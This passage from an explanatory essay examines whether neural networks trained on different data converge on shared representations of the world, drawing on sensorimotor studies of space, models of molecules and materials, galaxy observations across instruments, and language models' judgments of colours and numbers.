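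Researchers on both sides recognize this problem. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were mostly suited to tasks people find useful, and that their pictures showed everyday objects. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner still found shared dimensions in networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places. This makes it less likely that the shared dimensions come from the quirks of one collection. But people had selected all the collections, so the test couldn't rule out an influence common to them all.

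Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as random error does when a sample grows. This fits their view that some of the differences between networks are noise, which gives the strong claim some support. But people decide which words are common, so more text would bring the models closer together on whatever people write about, whether or not the world is divided that way. A better test would use data that depend less on human perception and habits, such as the measurements scientists use to train models of molecules.

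## Do systems with unfamiliar sensors, or none, find the same structure?

Researchers can avoid data that people have selected or described by studying an agent that doesn't know what its sensors measure. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) showed in *Is there something out there?* that a simulated organism of this kind can work out how many dimensions the surrounding space has.

### Counting the dimensions of space

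The agent sends motor commands and receives signals, but it doesn't know which signals come from an eye, which commands move a neck, or that anything exists outside it. It can still undo some of the changes in its signals by moving. If a lamp moves a metre away, the agent can restore the original view by moving a metre in the same direction, but no movement will restore it if the lamp breaks. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested in 1905 that people learn about space through changes they can undo in this way.

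The agent can count the independent changes of this kind. Let *p* be the number of independent ways its signals can change when only its body moves, *e* the number when only the surroundings change, and *b* the number when both do. If body and surroundings affected the signals in entirely different ways, *b* would equal *p* + *e*. Any shortfall is the number of ways in which either one can produce the same change, so that the body can cancel what the surroundings did. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which reimplements the method, gives the formula as

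*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*.

| World | Body only (*p*) | Surroundings only (*e*) | Both (*b*) | Overlap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eye and one lamp on a rail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One eye and two lamps on a rail | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A rat's head and nine lamps in a room | 14 | 27 | 35 | 6 |

On the rail, the eye's signals depend only on where the lamps are relative to the eye. Sliding the eye a centimetre to the left therefore has the same effect as sliding every lamp a centimetre to the right. A second lamp gives the surroundings another way to change, but the eye can still cancel only a shift that moves both lamps by the same amount, so the overlap is still 1.

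The rat comes from a simulation in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues. Its head had 80 light-sensitive cells in two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. The program scrambled these 90 signals into 300 before the algorithm received them, and it scrambled the motor commands too. The head had 16 controls, but they had only 14 distinct effects because each eye's pupil and eyelids both changed how much light got in. Six of these effects moved or turned the whole head, and eight adjusted the eyes. Nine lamps, each able to move in three directions, gave the surroundings 27 ways to change. Moving the head is equivalent to moving all the lamps together the opposite way, so only the eight eye adjustments added to the 27, for a total of 35.

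Rigid movement in three dimensions should produce an overlap of six, because a solid object can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. In *n* dimensions the number is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 3 on a flat surface and 10 in four dimensions. However, six controls that each cancelled one unrelated change would also give an overlap of six. To rule that out, the agent has to check how movements combine. Two slides have the same result in either order, but two turns about different axes usually don't. Philipona and colleagues had only begun this check.

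The count doesn't depend on what the sensors are like, as long as they supply the same information. The reading of a light meter near a bare bulb depends on the meter, but any meter gives a constant reading all the way round a sphere centred on the bulb. An agent with sensors that no animal has could therefore also arrive at six, if it met several conditions:

- It can act, and it can also keep still while the surroundings change.
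- The surroundings sometimes stay still while it moves.
- Its sensors register every way in which the surroundings can change.
- The surroundings sometimes change in ways that its own movements can cancel.

The simulation supplied all of this, and the program froze the lamps whenever the algorithm needed it to. An animal would have to recognize such moments for itself. This is still the clearest case in which the structure comes from the world rather than from human description. It shows that systems with very different sensors can extract three-dimensional space, but not that every successful system would, since the designers wrote the algorithm to look for it.

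### Space depends on what an agent can do

The lamps in the simulation never changed in brightness. If they could all have dimmed together, the rat could have cancelled the change by opening both pupils, and the count would have been 14 + 28 − 35 = 7. A fuller analysis could separate this seventh change from the rest, because dimming the lamps before any movement has the same result as dimming them after it. But the raw count includes every kind of change an agent can cancel, whether or not it is spatial.

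Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, developed this point with a simulated agent whose retina slides around inside its body. The agent scans a scene, jumps to a new place and scans again, then pairs the retina positions that gave the same signals before and after the jump. A given jump produces the same pairs whatever the scene contains, so an agent that has learned a jump while looking at a circle of lights can recognize it while looking at a star. When the scene also changed shape during the jump, the number of matching positions was less than 3% of the number for an unchanged scene, so a simple threshold could exclude those cases.

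This agent's retina can slide but not turn, so the agent would treat position as spatial and orientation as a non-spatial property, like colour. An agent that could stretch its retina and body would count stretching as another movement through space. The two agents live in the same physical space but would class different changes as spatial because their bodies differ, as the Umwelt view predicts.

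Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent that hears sustained notes and can only adjust which pitch its single sensor responds to best. When a chord moves up by a fixed interval, the agent can cancel the change by retuning the sensor. It develops a "space" in which chords are objects and transposing a chord moves it. Terekhov and O'Regan call this notion of space false, and suggest that our own three-dimensional space might likewise be a construct with no physical space behind it.

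The example supports only a weaker conclusion, that an agent can't tell from this kind of structure alone whether it has found physical space or something else with the same mathematics. The agent has correctly learned how chords relate to one another and to its own adjustments, which is a real regularity of its world. It is wrong only if it believes that chords travel through a room. The same reply applies to Hoffman's Invention of Symmetry theorem.

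### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models are a more practical test, because many of them take inputs that no animal senses. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, many of them versions of the same few designs. Some took the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others took molecules written as strings of letters and symbols. The set also included protein models and general-purpose language models.

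On a collection of small molecules, models that read strings and models that read atomic positions agreed more closely on which molecules were neighbours than vision and language networks had on pictures and captions. The strings show which atoms are bonded but not where the atoms are. These molecules were all close to their most stable shapes, so the bonds nearly determined the positions. The result therefore fits the weaker hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, that networks agree to the extent that their inputs share information.

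On materials similar to those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately were more like the best model. The weaker models differed from one another, as the Anna Karenina scenario predicts. Models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same design did.

When the team gave models trained on materials a set of large, varied molecules, nearly all performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations now grouped by model design instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the representations had collapsed, leaving out features that matter for such molecules. For example, if every model encoded little except a molecule's size, they would all arrange the molecules alike while leaving out the chemistry. Usama and Chang's language models were also more alike on problems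 that most of them got wrong. Models can therefore be highly similar because they share the same failings, so researchers need to check performance before they treat similarity as evidence that the models represent reality accurately.

### One theory behind much of the data

The atom models learned mainly from computer simulations, not measurements. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for most materials, so researchers use density functional theory, which needs an approximate formula for part of the electrons' energy. Edamadaka and colleagues list the formula used to generate the training data for 34 models. For 30 of them it was the same formula, PBE, although with two different sets of reference settings.

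The PBE formula was devised by people, but it is less arbitrary than a habit of photographing dogs because it approximates well-tested physics and its predictions have to agree reasonably well with experiments. But models trained on it will tend to share its errors as well as its successes, so 30 such models don't provide 30 independent pieces of evidence about the structure of matter.

One exception is a group of models called MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules differently from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF is stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve although better ones exist elsewhere. They point out that a rival model does better on a broader test. But MACE-OFF was also trained on different molecules, simulated with a different type of formula, and this may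 be why its representation differs. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Protein data avoid part of this problem because the sequences come from living organisms and many of the structures from laboratory measurements. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed almost twice as closely as the best-matched string and atom models did for small molecules. A protein's sequence largely determines how it folds, so the agreement probably reflects a real connection in nature. But some of the protein models were trained on both sequences and structures, which would also have increased the agreement.

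Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, looked more closely at seven atom models. They described each atom by how similar its representation was to those of a fixed set of reference atoms, usually 100, which put all seven models in one coordinate system. Every model grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, for instance placing chlorine near bromine. A model with random multipliers did not, so the seven models must have learned this grouping in training.

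The finer structure matched much less well, and no two models shared more than 38% of their nearest neighbours. When Li and Walsh compared how the models represented the difference between two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, six of them scored between 0.14 and 0.47 against the seventh, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Walsh says the work is advancing these models "toward Plato's 'ideal' reality". That description fits the broad arrangement of the elements better than the details of crystals.

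The two studies also disagree about the model Orb-v3. Li and Walsh found that it shared almost no neighbours with *equivariant* models, whose design guarantees that rotating a material rotates the predicted forces with it. Edamadaka and colleagues found that one version of Orb-v3 closely matched such models. Shi and colleagues argue that studies of the same networks often conflict because their measures test different things, which may explain this disagreement. Li and Walsh compared single atoms, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in a structure, which can hide local differences. Li and Walsh also report that neighbour overlap was higher before they converted the models to common coordinates.

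### The same galaxies through different instruments

Astronomers have data that depend less on human theory, because they can observe one galaxy with instruments that record quite different things. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used visible-light pictures from a telescope in Hawaii, infrared pictures from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. They tested eleven families of models. Most were trained on everyday photographs or text, and only two were built for astronomy.

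The team first tested how well a weighted sum of each model's numbers could predict three properties of a galaxy: the mass of its stars, how fast it forms stars relative to that mass, and its *redshift*, which is how much its light has been stretched and indicates its distance. Larger models did better, even though hardly any had been trained on galaxies. A family of models trained on galaxy pictures did no better than expected for their size.

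Models that encoded more of these properties also gave the same galaxies more similar neighbours across instruments, after a correction for chance. This was true even between pictures and spectra, which share almost no low-level patterns. The spectrum model was also never trained on pictures, so the galaxies are the most likely source of the similarity. When the team removed the directions that predicted the three properties from pairs of vision models, the similarity fell in all 21 pairs, but removing random directions did not reduce it.

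Agreement still depended on how the models were trained. Within most families, larger models agreed more across instruments or with models of nearly the same size, in 51 of 69 comparisons. In the DINOv3 family, where the smaller models had learned by imitating one large model, agreement rose with size in only 9 of 27 comparisons. As these smaller models increased in size, they became more like the model they imitated and less like other families, although they predicted galaxy properties at least as well. Better performance therefore didn't always make a model more similar to the others.

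Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested whether agreement between models about which galaxies are alike is enough to transfer knowledge from one instrument to another. Every comparison across 36 models showed more agreement than chance in at least one layer. Most of this agreement remained after the team removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so the models weren't just grouping galaxies by these properties. But larger models did not agree more after the team accounted for the width and design of the networks.

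For each of 31 models, the team then fitted a formula to predict redshift from the model's representations of one telescope's pictures, and applied it unchanged to the same model's representations of the other telescope's pictures. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. The average score was 0.50 when the formula was tested on pictures from the same telescope. Across telescopes, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43.

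A network can give galaxies the same neighbours for two telescopes even though a rule that reads redshift correctly from one telescope's pictures fails on the other's. Suppose the network places three galaxies at 1, 2 and 3 on a line when it processes the first telescope's pictures, and at 6, 7 and 8 when it processes the second's. The neighbours match perfectly. If the galaxies' redshifts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, dividing each position by ten gives the correct redshifts for the first telescope, but 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the second, an R² of −36.5.

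Subtracting 5 from each position would repair the formula, so this kind of failure does not necessarily mean that the network's representation lacks any physics. Huh and colleagues never claimed that a formula should carry over without adjustment, and Duraphe and colleagues describe their test as stricter. The failure does show that two representations can have similar neighbours without being interchangeable. The result also matters in practice, because in all eight of the team's comparisons, a scientist who chose a layer by its agreement across telescopes would have got worse predictions than one who chose it by testing predictions.

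### Senses learned from text alone

A language model trained only on text has no sensors. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and other researchers asked language models to judge how similar sensations are in six domains, including colour, pitch and taste. The models' answers agreed well with human judgments. Their colour judgments reproduced the colour wheel, and their pitch judgments formed a spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together.

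The colour wheel suggests that this structure came at least partly from human perception. As in Shepard's colour circle, red and violet are neighbours because of human vision, not because of their wavelengths. A model can learn this fact about people from text because people write about colours as they see them. If bees could write, a model trained on their descriptions would presumably arrange colours differently. The origin of the pitch spiral is less clear. Doubling a note's frequency raises it by an octave, which is a fact about sound, but whether the two notes sound alike depends on the listener.

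People don't put everything they sense into words. In 2025 Xu and colleagues compared language models with human ratings of several thousand concepts. Agreement was weakest for sensory features, especially those that involve moving the body, such as how people use their hands with an object. Models that had also learned from pictures came closer to people on visual features. This fits the idea that a system's representations depend on the information it receives, and suggests that text can't fully substitute for a body. However, the models in both studies are now far behind the best ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

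Numbers make it easier to tell whether a structure came from the world, because 331 is closer to 357 than to 231 for any creature that can measure quantities. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models from 2024 to judge the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999.

The models' answers mixed two kinds of similarity. One was closeness in size, on a scale that compresses large numbers, as human judgments do. The other was how few digits need changing, adding or deleting to turn one number into the other. By that measure, 331 is closer to 231, which differs in one digit, than to 357, which differs in two. Size alone explained 61% of the variation in the answers, digits alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%.

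Ambiguity in the question may explain some of this, since 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of the digits but didn't remove it. In another test, which had a clear right answer, the models chose which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target, and similar digits sometimes led them to the wrong tube.

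In base 10, the size of the numbers explained far more of one model's answers than their digits did. When the team wrote the same numbers in base 4, where 331 becomes 11023, the digits explained more than size. These models had captured the order of the numbers, but they still treated some numbers as similar because of how people write them.
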